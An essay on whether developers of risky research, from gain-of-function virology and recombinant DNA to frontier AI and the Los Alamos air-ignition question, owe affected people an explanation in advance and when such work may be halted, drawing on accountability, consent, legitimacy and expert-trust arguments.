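# Whether experts owe the public an explanation before building dangerous technology, and when research may be stopped

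## What explaining in advance and blocking research mean

Some research endangers people who have no part in it. Suppose a university laboratory plans to alter a flu virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals, to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. The team says the experiment is safe, but if they are wrong and the virus gets out, people in the surrounding city and on other continents could die. Nobody has asked these people whether they accept the risk. Most will never hear of the experiment, and few of those who do can check the safety claim, which requires knowledge of virology, air filtration and how often laboratories have accidents.

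The first question is what, before starting, a team owes the people its project could harm. Advance explanation means giving them reasons and evidence for the project's safety before anyone takes the risky step. The second question is who, if anyone, may stop the team while nothing has yet gone wrong. Blocking means any restriction that keeps research from happening, from a halt that researchers choose for themselves to a criminal ban.

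Both questions have come up in several fields. Physicists have assured the public that an experiment would not destroy the world. Geneticists halted some of their own work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources) in 1974, and citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later reviewed such work. Virologists have argued over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biologists have argued over mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, though nobody can build them yet. In AI, the disputes concern what OpenAI told the public in 2026 about its frontier models (the most capable of their time) and when it stopped training them. They also concern a proposal to prohibit superintelligence, which is roughly AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though legal texts define it differently.

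### Four things that go by the name of explanation

The flu laboratory could give notice by stating on its website that it works with altered flu strains. It could give reasons by describing the sealed rooms, filters and training that it expects to keep the virus in. It could hand over evidence that others can check, such as filter tests, accident logs and the calculation behind its estimate of how likely an escape is. Or it could accept a duty to answer objections. If an engineer then pointed out that both exhaust fans run off one power supply, the team would have to reply, and change the plan if it had no good reply.

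Notice matters because people can't object to work they haven't heard of, but notice alone is not advance explanation. Reasons without evidence show outsiders what to doubt, but otherwise help them little more than a bare claim would. In some dangerous industries, engineers provide both in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so a safety case for handling the virus in a sealed room doesn't show that posting samples to another laboratory is safe.

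A duty to answer objections requires more than publishing a thorough document. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body with standing to judge. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because a laboratory can put every record online without any particular body ever examining them. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes much the same stages and notes that a detailed account need not lead to a sustained debate or any sanction.

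Bovens's definition of accountability is hard to apply to dangerous research because it covers only what an actor has already done. He treats consultation beforehand as separate, because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. But an explanation given after an experiment is of little use to the people it has killed. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) makes a similar point about insurance, which cannot pay out after humanity has gone extinct. One of Bovens's own examples suggests a partial solution. Some parliamentary committees require ministers to explain and justify their positions before they travel to negotiations in Brussels, and a minister who fails to convince the committee may have to change position. Explaining an experiment in advance would work in the same way if the researchers had a duty to answer objections.

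### Who the explanation is for

The people with the most at stake are often the least able to use the evidence. A resident of the city can judge whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking for better warning of a pandemic, but usually cannot tell whether the risk really is one in a million. The residents' representatives, in a city council or a parliament, can question the team in public and change the law, but few of them know more virology than the people who elected them. Regulators have staff who can interpret a filter test, and they can refuse permission where a statute allows it. Outside experts may be the most likely to find a mistake, but they have no power to stop the research.

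An explanation that satisfies one audience may fail another. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, which he says ask for different information and apply different standards. A virologist's peers may want to know whether the method is sound, but their approval does not tell a council why the work has to happen in the middle of a city.

It is less obvious why the public should count as an audience. Voters can call a minister to account because they delegated their power to the minister, but the residents delegated none to the laboratory. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives a second ground, which is being affected by a decision, and holds that this ground is stronger when those affected had no part in making it. The book is about governments, but the ground fits the laboratory well. However, people who claim to be affected normally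 have to show that a decision left them worse off, and nobody can show that before the experiment has taken place. A virus that could spread worldwide might also affect everyone, and no parliament represents the whole world.

Most outsiders cannot check the evidence themselves, so they depend on whoever checks it for them. Independent review means assessment by people who neither do the work nor gain from its going ahead. Real arrangements meet that standard to different degrees. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a 2013 American framework that sent certain flu proposals for review to the health department, one level above the agency that would fund them. The aim was "some measure of independence", and the independence was only partial because the funding agency belongs to the same department. A policy that the US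 government issued in July 2026 requires more independence, at least as written. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), borderline proposals must now pass review by an independent third-party body that serves the whole government.

Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the list of mutations that make a flu virus spread. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, separates the risk of an accident from the risk that somebody misuses the results. This distinction helps because much of the evidence about accidents, such as filter tests and logs, would be of little use to a terrorist, so the team can publish it. For the mutations, the team might show the evidence only to vetted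 reviewers and give the public the reasons and the reviewers' verdict. That is a weaker explanation, and how much weaker depends on whether the reviewers are independent.

### Who blocks research, and what they stop

Blocking research means preventing some piece of work from happening. This usually applies to capability research, which is meant to make a technology able to do more rather than to make it safer. A rule that only governs how the work is done, such as a requirement that the flu team wear respirators, does not block the experiment.

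Safety research can't always be separated from research that adds capability. Gain-of-function research broadly covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, but in policy debates the phrase usually means experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Epstein notes that this double meaning confused American policy for a decade. Scientists who do the more dangerous experiments generally say the purpose is protection, since the work may show which natural strains to fear. The stated purpose makes it safety work, but its immediate effect is to add capability by producing a more transmissible virus.

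The mildest form of blocking is a voluntary moratorium, a temporary halt that researchers impose on themselves. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that a moratorium suspends something otherwise permitted, so it needs either a fixed term or an event that ends it, and a permanent moratorium is a contradiction. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on some of their experiments, and it lasted about a year. A voluntary moratorium binds only those who agree to it, and no authority punishes anyone who breaks it.

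The definition is harder to apply when the condition is very demanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt to advanced AI that could last "years, decades, or centuries" and would end once humanity has justified confidence that further development will not cause a catastrophe. The proposal names a condition, so it passes Kaan and colleagues' test. But if nobody ever meets that condition, the halt will be hard to tell from a ban.

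In a funding pause, whoever pays for the research stops the money. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it had adopted a new policy, and it let the heads of its agencies exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The July 2026 policy bars federal funding, with no end date, for what it defines as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a newsletter of the campaign group Biosafety Now, points to a footnote that extends the bar to the creation of mirror organisms. A headline such as *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, suggests a halt to the work itself. That is close to the truth for a laboratory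 that depends on federal grants, but a company that takes no federal money has no such funding to lose.

A licence requirement forbids the work until a regulator permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes drug approval and nuclear power licensing as precedents for licensing AI models. Kaan and colleagues point out that many countries already control the editing of human embryos this way, through the licences they require for assisted reproduction. Licensing is the form of blocking most closely tied to explanation, since an applicant who cannot explain why the work is safe should not get the licence.

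Limits on publication let an experiment go ahead but stop its results from spreading. Authors can hold back their own papers, as the physicist Leo Szilard did in February 1940 with a paper on atomic research. A journal can cut the details or restrict them to qualified readers. Governments can classify the work, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* discusses giving agencies that power over AI research. These limits address information hazards but don't prevent accidents, such as the flu virus escaping through a torn glove.

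The last form of blocking is a legal ban, imposed by a legislature or a treaty, which stops the activity itself, whoever pays for it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions on AI into those on a capability (what a system can do), those on a use and those on an outcome. A capability ban implies that somebody evaluates the system beforehand, whereas an outcome ban relies on incident reports and liability after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic or anything else that nobody can undo.

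Governments can also combine these forms or introduce them in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would restrict some AI research by law, but suggests that countries could begin by restricting publication and funding. The reasoning is that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a paid job, so most will leave work that cannot be funded or published, even if nobody is prosecuted.

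### How the two questions bear on each other

Outsiders cannot consent to a risk if they are told only that the work is safe. The residents around the flu laboratory can decide whether to trust the team, but they cannot agree to the risk without knowing its size and causes. If consent matters to whether the work may go ahead, the missing explanation is itself a reason to wait.

A team can explain its work well and still be proposing something unacceptable. Suppose it publishes everything, answers every objection, and honestly estimates that each year of work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape that would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year (ten million divided by 10,000), so the residents would have a strong reason to refuse even if the explanation were faultless. Another team may have done its calculation correctly and run no real risk, but be too arrogant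 or too badly organised to show anyone the work. Blocking that team would stop a harmless experiment, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the project is safe or dangerous.

What to do in that position depends on the burden of proof, meaning whether the builder must show that the work is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous. The burden matters most where evidence is thin. Paul Berg, the Stanford scientist who led the call for the 1974 halt, later recalled, in a passage that Sundaram quotes, that no concrete data pointed to a health risk from recombinant DNA and that no data ruled one out. Given those facts, the experiments go ahead if critics carry the burden and wait if builders do.

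Virologists divided along this line in 2014. One group, as Epstein recounts, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group replied that such work can be done safely, and that risk-benefit analyses are hard to assess accurately because research results are so often unexpected. If nobody can assess the risks accurately, that weakens the rival group's own assurance of safety as well as the critics' estimates of danger.

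The terms for ending a halt also show who bears the burden of proof. The American funding pause of 2014 was to end when the government adopted a policy, which didn't require anyone to show that a particular experiment was safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an AI halt that would end only with justified confidence, so the builders would have to explain their work well enough to earn that confidence before they could resume.

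## Why builders might owe the public an explanation

Where the law puts the burden of proof on builders, they have to explain their work to get permission for it. Often no law does, and builders may still owe outsiders an explanation. There are four arguments that they do, based on consent, legitimacy, what laypeople can know, and prudence, and they lead to somewhat different duties.

### Consent

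If you have a right that other people not harm you, it seems to follow that they also may not put you at risk of harm unless you agree or they have a justification you could accept. The residents around the flu laboratory can neither agree to the risk nor accept a justification for it if they don't know about it, so the team must explain the risk before taking it.

Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that spelling out what this right involves leads to notorious puzzles. One is that the right seems to forbid almost everything. Even making toast carries a tiny chance of burning down the building with a neighbour inside. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that in a technological society our actions constantly endanger others, so an unqualified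 right against all risk would be entirely implausible. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, separates the risks that people may impose only with consent from those they may impose without it, but it is hard to decide where the line between them falls.

If the right applied only above a certain level of risk to each person, it could rule out Russian roulette and allow toast, but it would also allow the flu laboratory. In the earlier example, an escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people. With about eight billion people in the world, the average person's chance of dying this way in a given year is about 1 in 8 million (1/10,000 × 10 million/8 billion). Most people accept larger risks than that from their neighbours' driving. Because the risk is spread over everyone, a right that depends only on the risk to each person would not rule it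 out, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

Adding up the expected harms and benefits would account for that risk, but the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that this method makes no moral distinction between endangering yourself and endangering someone else for the same gain. On that view, the 1,000 expected deaths are acceptable as long as the research is expected to save 1,001 people, whoever they are.

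Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has a better test. He argues that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. Driving more or less passes, since drivers endanger each other and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Flu research might pass too, if it would give the residents better vaccines. Whether it passes depends on how likely the virus is to escape, what the experiment could teach, and who would receive the vaccines. The team knows most of this and the residents know almost none of it, so the residents can barely apply Hansson's test until the team explains.

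Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, draws on medical ethics. He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its dangers show up only in use. A doctor who runs a trial needs the informed consent of every subject, but if an experiment on a city required this, a single refusal would stop it. Van de Poel instead asks that the experimenters inform the people affected, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that its subjects have some influence over how it runs and when it stops.

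Individual consent would protect the residents poorly in any case. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar (2024) argues that consent loses its moral force when other people's choices determine the outcome whatever you decide. He is writing about sharing data with online platforms, but the same applies to the laboratory. If enough neighbours accept it, a resident who refuses is still exposed to the same risk. The consent argument therefore supports a duty to give the people at risk a justification they could accept, with the evidence for it, but not a veto for each of them.

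### Legitimacy

Lazar's own argument for explanation concerns power. He developed it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) for the AI systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about people.

1. Power is the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you.
2. Such power is in tension with individual freedom, with equality between people, and with a community's control over its own affairs. Good results can outweigh these objections, but some of the wrong remains.
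3. To answer the objections properly, the powerful must also use their power in the right way, under known limits and with means of challenge, and must have the right to use it. For power that governs people, that right comes from democratic authorisation.
4. The community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these standards.
5. It can find out only if they can explain how they reached their decisions and on whose authority.

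The powerful owe an explanation, mainly to the political community as a whole. It should let a reasonably competent citizen tell whether they are using their power properly.

Step 4 is the least obvious, and Lazar supports it with a story. A town appoints 100 special litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop, but he can't prove that he is a constable rather than a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. He also compares authorisation with consent, which counts for little when it is uninformed, and which people can withdraw only if they know what they have agreed to.

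This argument does not apply directly to the flu laboratory. Lazar's strictest standards are for power that governs, meaning power that settles and enforces the rules of an institution, and a virology team enforces no rules on the city. However, Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts the risks that one person exposes another to as part of the power he has over her. A very small influence on each of very many people, he argues, can amount to a great deal of power over the group, which describes a thinly spread pandemic risk rather well. He also thinks that we can ask of every kind of power whether it is used in the right way and by the right people, and that these questions become more demanding as the stakes rise. That seems enough to apply a weaker version of the argument to dangerous research. This is still an extension of the 2022 argument, and anyone who thinks that imposing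 a risk is not a use of power will reject it.

Lazar himself takes a similar step for AI. Several laboratories say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that matches people at any cognitive task. In the lecture on platforms, Lazar observes that their researchers typically assume their only job is to make such a system act on human values. That assumption addresses what the power is for but not who may create it. He asks on what basis the laboratories should "consider themselves democratically authorised" to pursue the technology at all.

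Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that AI companies currently have no basis for deciding on everyone's behalf whether to build AGI. A few people at very few companies are making that choice, and a board of directors can't represent everyone it will affect, however public-spirited its members. Lazar and Pascal therefore want a "democratic greenlight", a public decision on whether to build AGI, in addition to guardrails on how companies build it. (A later proposal to prohibit superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting the ban.) They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public to comment on its models still chooses which questions are open, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine the agenda. In slides for a later talk, *Navigating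 the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar calls the question of whether to build AGI at all "obvious but under-examined", though less under-examined since a public backlash began.

A laboratory might reply that it obeys laws made by an elected legislature. This is a fair reply, and a licence from an elected government would strengthen it. But Lazar notes, again about platforms, that authorisation by a state seems morally irrelevant to people who don't belong to that state. The American government can't give permission on behalf of people in Lagos, and a virus may reach them just as it reaches Americans.

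Another reply is that if this laboratory doesn't build the technology, somebody else will. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that talk of AGI gives the whole subject "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse not to act. The claim about rivals could still be true, but outsiders need evidence of who the rivals are and how close they have come. This evidence is especially important because the public is badly placed to judge whether there is a race if it hears about it only from the companies taking part. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by the heads of AI companies, finds that one set of firms now holds the authority both to build the technology and to define what it means.

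Another view is that such decisions are best left to researchers, because they understand the work and the public mostly doesn't. On this view, an organisation that tries to answer to everybody will find people misreading its statements, publish less, and end up talking only through its press office, whereas a small circle of trusted evaluators would keep it more honest than a vague duty to the public. Lazar rejects the general form of this position, that competence alone gives a right to exercise power, because a wise and benign dictator is still a dictator. This argument won't persuade someone who cares only about results.

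Virologists can estimate the risk of their research, but they have no special skill in judging whether earlier warning of a pandemic is worth that risk. Their next grant may also depend on the answer. There is a good case for having trusted evaluators review the work independently, but the public still has to know who the evaluators are and what they concluded.

### Knowledge

Most people get most of their beliefs about science from experts. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational, and that scientists also rely on each other, since no member of a large team can check everything the others did. But people still have to decide which experts to rely on. The team may tell the residents that the experiment is safe, while a critic with similar qualifications tells them it isn't.

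The argument from knowledge starts with the fact that outsiders have to rely on experts. They can reasonably do so only when they have some evidence that the experts are reliable. The builders have much of this evidence, so they should make it available before anyone has to rely on them.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains why this matters so much to people outside the field. For them, the possibility that the experts are wrong can be a dominant part of the risk, and experts often don't realise it. Suppose the team puts the chance of an escape at one in a million, but one in a hundred such calculations is badly wrong. The residents then have more reason to worry about an error in the calculation than about the one-in-a-million chance.

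Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who studied how people learn from each other, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The novice can look at the arguments. The residents may not follow the virology, but they can notice that the team changed the subject when the critic asked about the exhaust fans' shared power supply. This is weak evidence, because the person who argues better may know less virology.

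The novice can ask what other experts think, but the number who agree matters less than it appears to. Fifty virologists who agree with a colleague's estimate add little support for it if they are only repeating it, and more if they worked it out separately.

The novice can also see how qualified judges rate the two experts by looking at their degrees, posts, prizes and reviews of their work. This will expose a crank but does little to help the novice choose between two professors.

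Interests and biases are easier for a layperson to understand. The team wants its grant, and the critic may run a campaign that needs donations. In a small field where everyone depends on the same funder, agreement among experts is also weaker evidence because they share an interest.

The last kind of evidence is the track record, which Goldman thought might be the best of the five. A layperson who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still see whether it comes. But a track record is least useful for judging the risk of the disasters that matter most. A laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic escape has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without one. A laboratory that is 100 times as dangerous still has about a 90% chance. Residents can therefore learn very little from ten clean years about which of the two they live beside. They could learn more from a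 log of torn gloves and failed filters, because small accidents happen more often.

Based on Goldman's list, the residents need an explanation that includes the team's replies to its critics, the names of the reviewers and how the team chose them, the team's sources of money, and the accident log. Without this information, they can judge the team members only by their job titles and how they present themselves.

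Most patients would choose a drug that works better over one whose workings their doctor can explain, which might suggest that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar replies that this choice is sensible in medicine because trials can verify that the drug works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Where all three conditions hold, people can put up with a lot of opacity. Dangerous research lacks the first almost by definition, because nobody can run a trial of a pandemic. It can also lack the third, because a company trying to release its product before a competitor doesn't want quite the same thing as the people at risk.

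Some of the reasoning is too technical for outsiders, but Lazar asks what rules the decision-makers followed, what evidence they used, who was responsible and who authorised them. He doesn't ask for a technical account of how an AI model works, which even its makers can't fully give. For cases where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes such as published principles on what a system will and won't do, short letters of reasons in plain language, and a way for people to contest an outcome and get a proper reply. Citizens can also learn more than experts expect, as those of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976 when they judged the claims of rival scientists. Where a claim is too hard to simplify, the residents have to rely on reviewers, and Goldman's questions then apply to the reviewers.

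Openness can spread dangerous knowledge, which is why the flu team might show its list of mutations only to vetted reviewers. Lazar thinks the duty to explain is no weaker when such secrecy is needed. He gives the example of an army that uses AI against an enemy. The army shouldn't explain its decisions to the enemy, but should explain them in a secure setting to the representatives of the people it protects.

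An explanation could also reveal the builder's methods to rivals. Lazar mentions that OpenAI did not disclose the training data for GPT-4, its most powerful model in 2023, or the model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). A competitor could learn a lot from a full training recipe, but much less from the results of safety tests and the rule for when the company stops, which are what the public mostly needs. Some of what the public needs would also help competitors, and a company can reasonably show those details to reviewers under a promise of confidentiality.

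The philosopher Stephen John raises the more troubling objection that transparency can destroy trust that scientists deserve. Many people falsely believe that honest experts agree and never have to make judgement calls. When these people see how scientists really work, they trust them less, even if the scientists have done nothing wrong. If the flu team published its log, for example, residents might find forty torn gloves recorded there. That may be normal for a careful laboratory that writes everything down, but a careless laboratory with an empty log would look safer.

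Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, gives the best reply. She argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, and that this requires claims people can assess, which a large number of documents may not provide. A count of forty torn gloves means little on its own, but a council could question it if the laboratory also reported that the gloves tore over 20,000 hours of work, what the figures were at similar laboratories, and what the team did after each tear. This doesn't fully answer John's objection, because somebody has to choose the comparison and the residents must trust that person. But hiding the log to protect trust is worse, because people who live near a bad laboratory will then trust it as much as people who live near a good one trust theirs.

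### Prudence

Finally, explaining first is in the builder's own interest. To finish a project, a builder needs the cooperation of cities, funders, voters and sometimes customers. People who discover that someone has been running risks near them without telling them tend to withhold that cooperation, even if the risks were small.

In 2024, for example, researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay. They were studying marine cloud brightening, the idea that adding salt particles to low clouds over the sea would make them reflect more sunlight and so cool the climate. City leaders learned of the project from press coverage, and the city told the researchers to stop. The city's consultants then found little risk to health, but the city council still refused to let the test resume.

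A few public meetings beforehand might have saved the experiment, since the reassuring evidence came only after the researchers had lost some of the city's goodwill. But some opponents disliked the whole idea of altering the climate on purpose, and no facts about salt spray were going to change their minds, so earlier notice might only have brought the refusal sooner.

Alameda also illustrates the objection that the public may err. If the consultants were right, the city stopped a nearly harmless test, and everybody lost what it would have taught. Letting outsiders decide carries that risk, and a builder who explains may not avoid it. The council had good reason to listen to its consultants about whether the spray would make people ill. But it also had to consider whether Alameda wanted to host research into changing the climate, and the consultants had no special standing on that question.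 An explanation can correct a mistake about the health risk, but it can only inform the decision about hosting the research.

Writers on AI make the prudential case on a larger scale. Abiri argues that social media gave people far more access to information and to an audience, but that the companies still faced a crisis because the public never accepted their right to set the rules. He expects AI systems that work well but lack recognised authority to meet resistance and regulatory backlash too. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, points to growing opposition to data centres and thinks a mass movement against AI is possible. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who, after three months of briefing, would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one of the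 three to win federal contracts. The council would give the public more say than it has now, but it would decide only how models behave, not whether anyone builds them, so by Lazar and Pascal's standard it is closer to input than to control.

Prudence is a weak basis for a duty to explain. A builder who expects to finish before anybody notices has no prudential reason to explain. And if the aim is to calm people down, a good advertising campaign might do that more easily than an honest account of the risks. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful, and people can hold such a belief for bad reasons. He sees this limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its reasoned rulings may help people accept how Meta moderates speech, but they don't show why Meta should have that power. Prudence gives many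 builders an extra motive to explain, but it doesn't determine what an honest explanation has to contain.

### The demand that AI laboratories give their reasons

Some leaders of frontier AI companies say the technology they are building could kill everyone. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post from October 2023 or earlier, begins by noting that three of the big laboratories described AI with the wrong goals as a possible threat to humanity's existence and admitted that they didn't know how to make AGI safe, but kept trying to build it.

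The post allows that this could be reasonable in special circumstances. A laboratory might believe that a less careful competitor or another country, particularly China, would otherwise get there first. It might fear a world in which several powers each have such systems. Or it might think that safety researchers need large models to experiment on, and that larger ones are coming regardless. The post asks each laboratory to tell the public and policymakers that the work is dangerous and which of these reasons it relies on. It also asks each laboratory to name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping.

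This last request seems the most valuable. If a company builds because a reckless rival is six months behind, its plans should change if that rival collapses or agrees to stop. If the company never stated this condition, it can keep citing the race after the race has ended, and nobody can show that it broke its word.

Candour could put a company at a disadvantage, one commenter on the post argued. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people while Meta kept calling such fears scaremongering, business customers might prefer Meta, and regulators might target OpenAI first. Another commenter replied that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that his technology could end civilisation at around 25%. That commenter knew of no significant loss to Anthropic as a result. Somebody also suggested that the laboratories publish their statements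 simultaneously, so that none has to go first, though antitrust law might prevent this.

The reply about Amodei weakens the worry about cost, but a number that a chief executive gives in an interview comes without the method behind it and commits the company to nothing. One commenter wanted the estimates together with the data and processes that produced them, which would give the public evidence as well as reasons. Another noted that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but had not explained what would make it decide to stop. AI disclosure laws have since required some developers to publish how they manage their risks, but not why they take them.

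A laboratory could publish the kind of statement the post asks for and carry on as before. If only the laboratory can observe whether its stopping condition has been met, the public cannot check whether it is keeping its promise to stop. Either outsiders must be able to observe the condition themselves, or independent reviewers need enough access to observe it for them.

### The duty that survives

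These arguments can support a fairly demanding duty. Anyone about to expose outsiders to a serious risk they can't easily avoid should first tell them how large the risk is and why it is worth taking. The builder should back this with evidence that the outsiders, or independent reviewers acting for them, can test, and should answer serious objections and say what would make it stop. Whether a risk is serious has to depend on the total harm and on whether anyone could undo it, since a small chance of death for each person can add up to a great many deaths.

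The case for owing the public an explanation rests mainly on Hansson's test, because people can't judge whether a risk is fair to them without knowing what it is and what they stand to gain. Lazar's argument extends the duty from the nearest neighbours to the whole community, but only if imposing risk counts as a form of power. Builders would owe the explanation even when it was in their interest to stay silent.

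The duty to explain doesn't require consent from every person at risk, or agreement from the public as a whole. Researchers don't have to teach the public virology, publish a list of dangerous mutations, or tell competitors how to train a model. Those who endanger only themselves, or who add no more risk than people face in ordinary life, don't owe the public an explanation. Meeting the duty also doesn't entitle anyone to go ahead.

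## Physicists' assurances that an experiment would not destroy the world

In the 1940s, physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb would set the air on fire, and half a century later, others had to work out whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. Both groups concluded that their experiment was safe, and nobody has since found a good reason to think they were wrong. But the bomb-makers gave their assurance in secret, while the collider physicists published theirs, which allowed critics to find some mistakes.

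### The secret assurance at Los Alamos

The first atomic bombs got their energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller asked what the heat of such a bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made some fuse, and this heated the surrounding air enough to make others fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

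In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists on the bomb project, recalled what happened next. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. Teller later had a colleague, Emil Konopinski, study the problem more thoroughly.

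Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. But electrons in such hot air also move fast, and they give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes instead of keeping the region hot.

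Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy gains and losses in a report known as LA-602, dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made pessimistic assumptions, including that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. The losses still "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

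They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which they admitted was disquieting. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would cool the air further.

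The end of the report is less reassuring. The three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not considered. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments to support it made further work highly desirable.

It is harder to say how much of this the physicists had established before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, and Bethe insisted that the matter had been absolutely clear before the test. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to exaggerate the contrast.

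The world's population had no chance to object because the project was secret, though some officials did hear of the danger. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes one of the scientists complaining that the danger had been mentioned in a document sent to Washington, where people kept noticing it and asking about it. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time magazine reported, but the public could not read LA-602 until the government declassified it in 1973.

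In 1946, when the United States was about to test atomic bombs at sea, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Hans Bethe that to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of destroying the world looked very weak. He mostly feared that the public would later learn how flimsy the evidence had been and turn against science in general.

The evidence eventually became much stronger. After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air whose nuclei fused far more readily than measurements allow. The reactions stopped in a tiny fraction of a second, after producing less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy. A simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, a form of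 hydrogen that fuses relatively easily, did not burn either. Batzel, the laboratory's director, called ignition "completely impossible".

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. AI Impacts calculates that this limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, based on the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

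Bethe called the story nonsense. He wrote in 1976 that there was never any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible", and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) gives reason to doubt the interview itself, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

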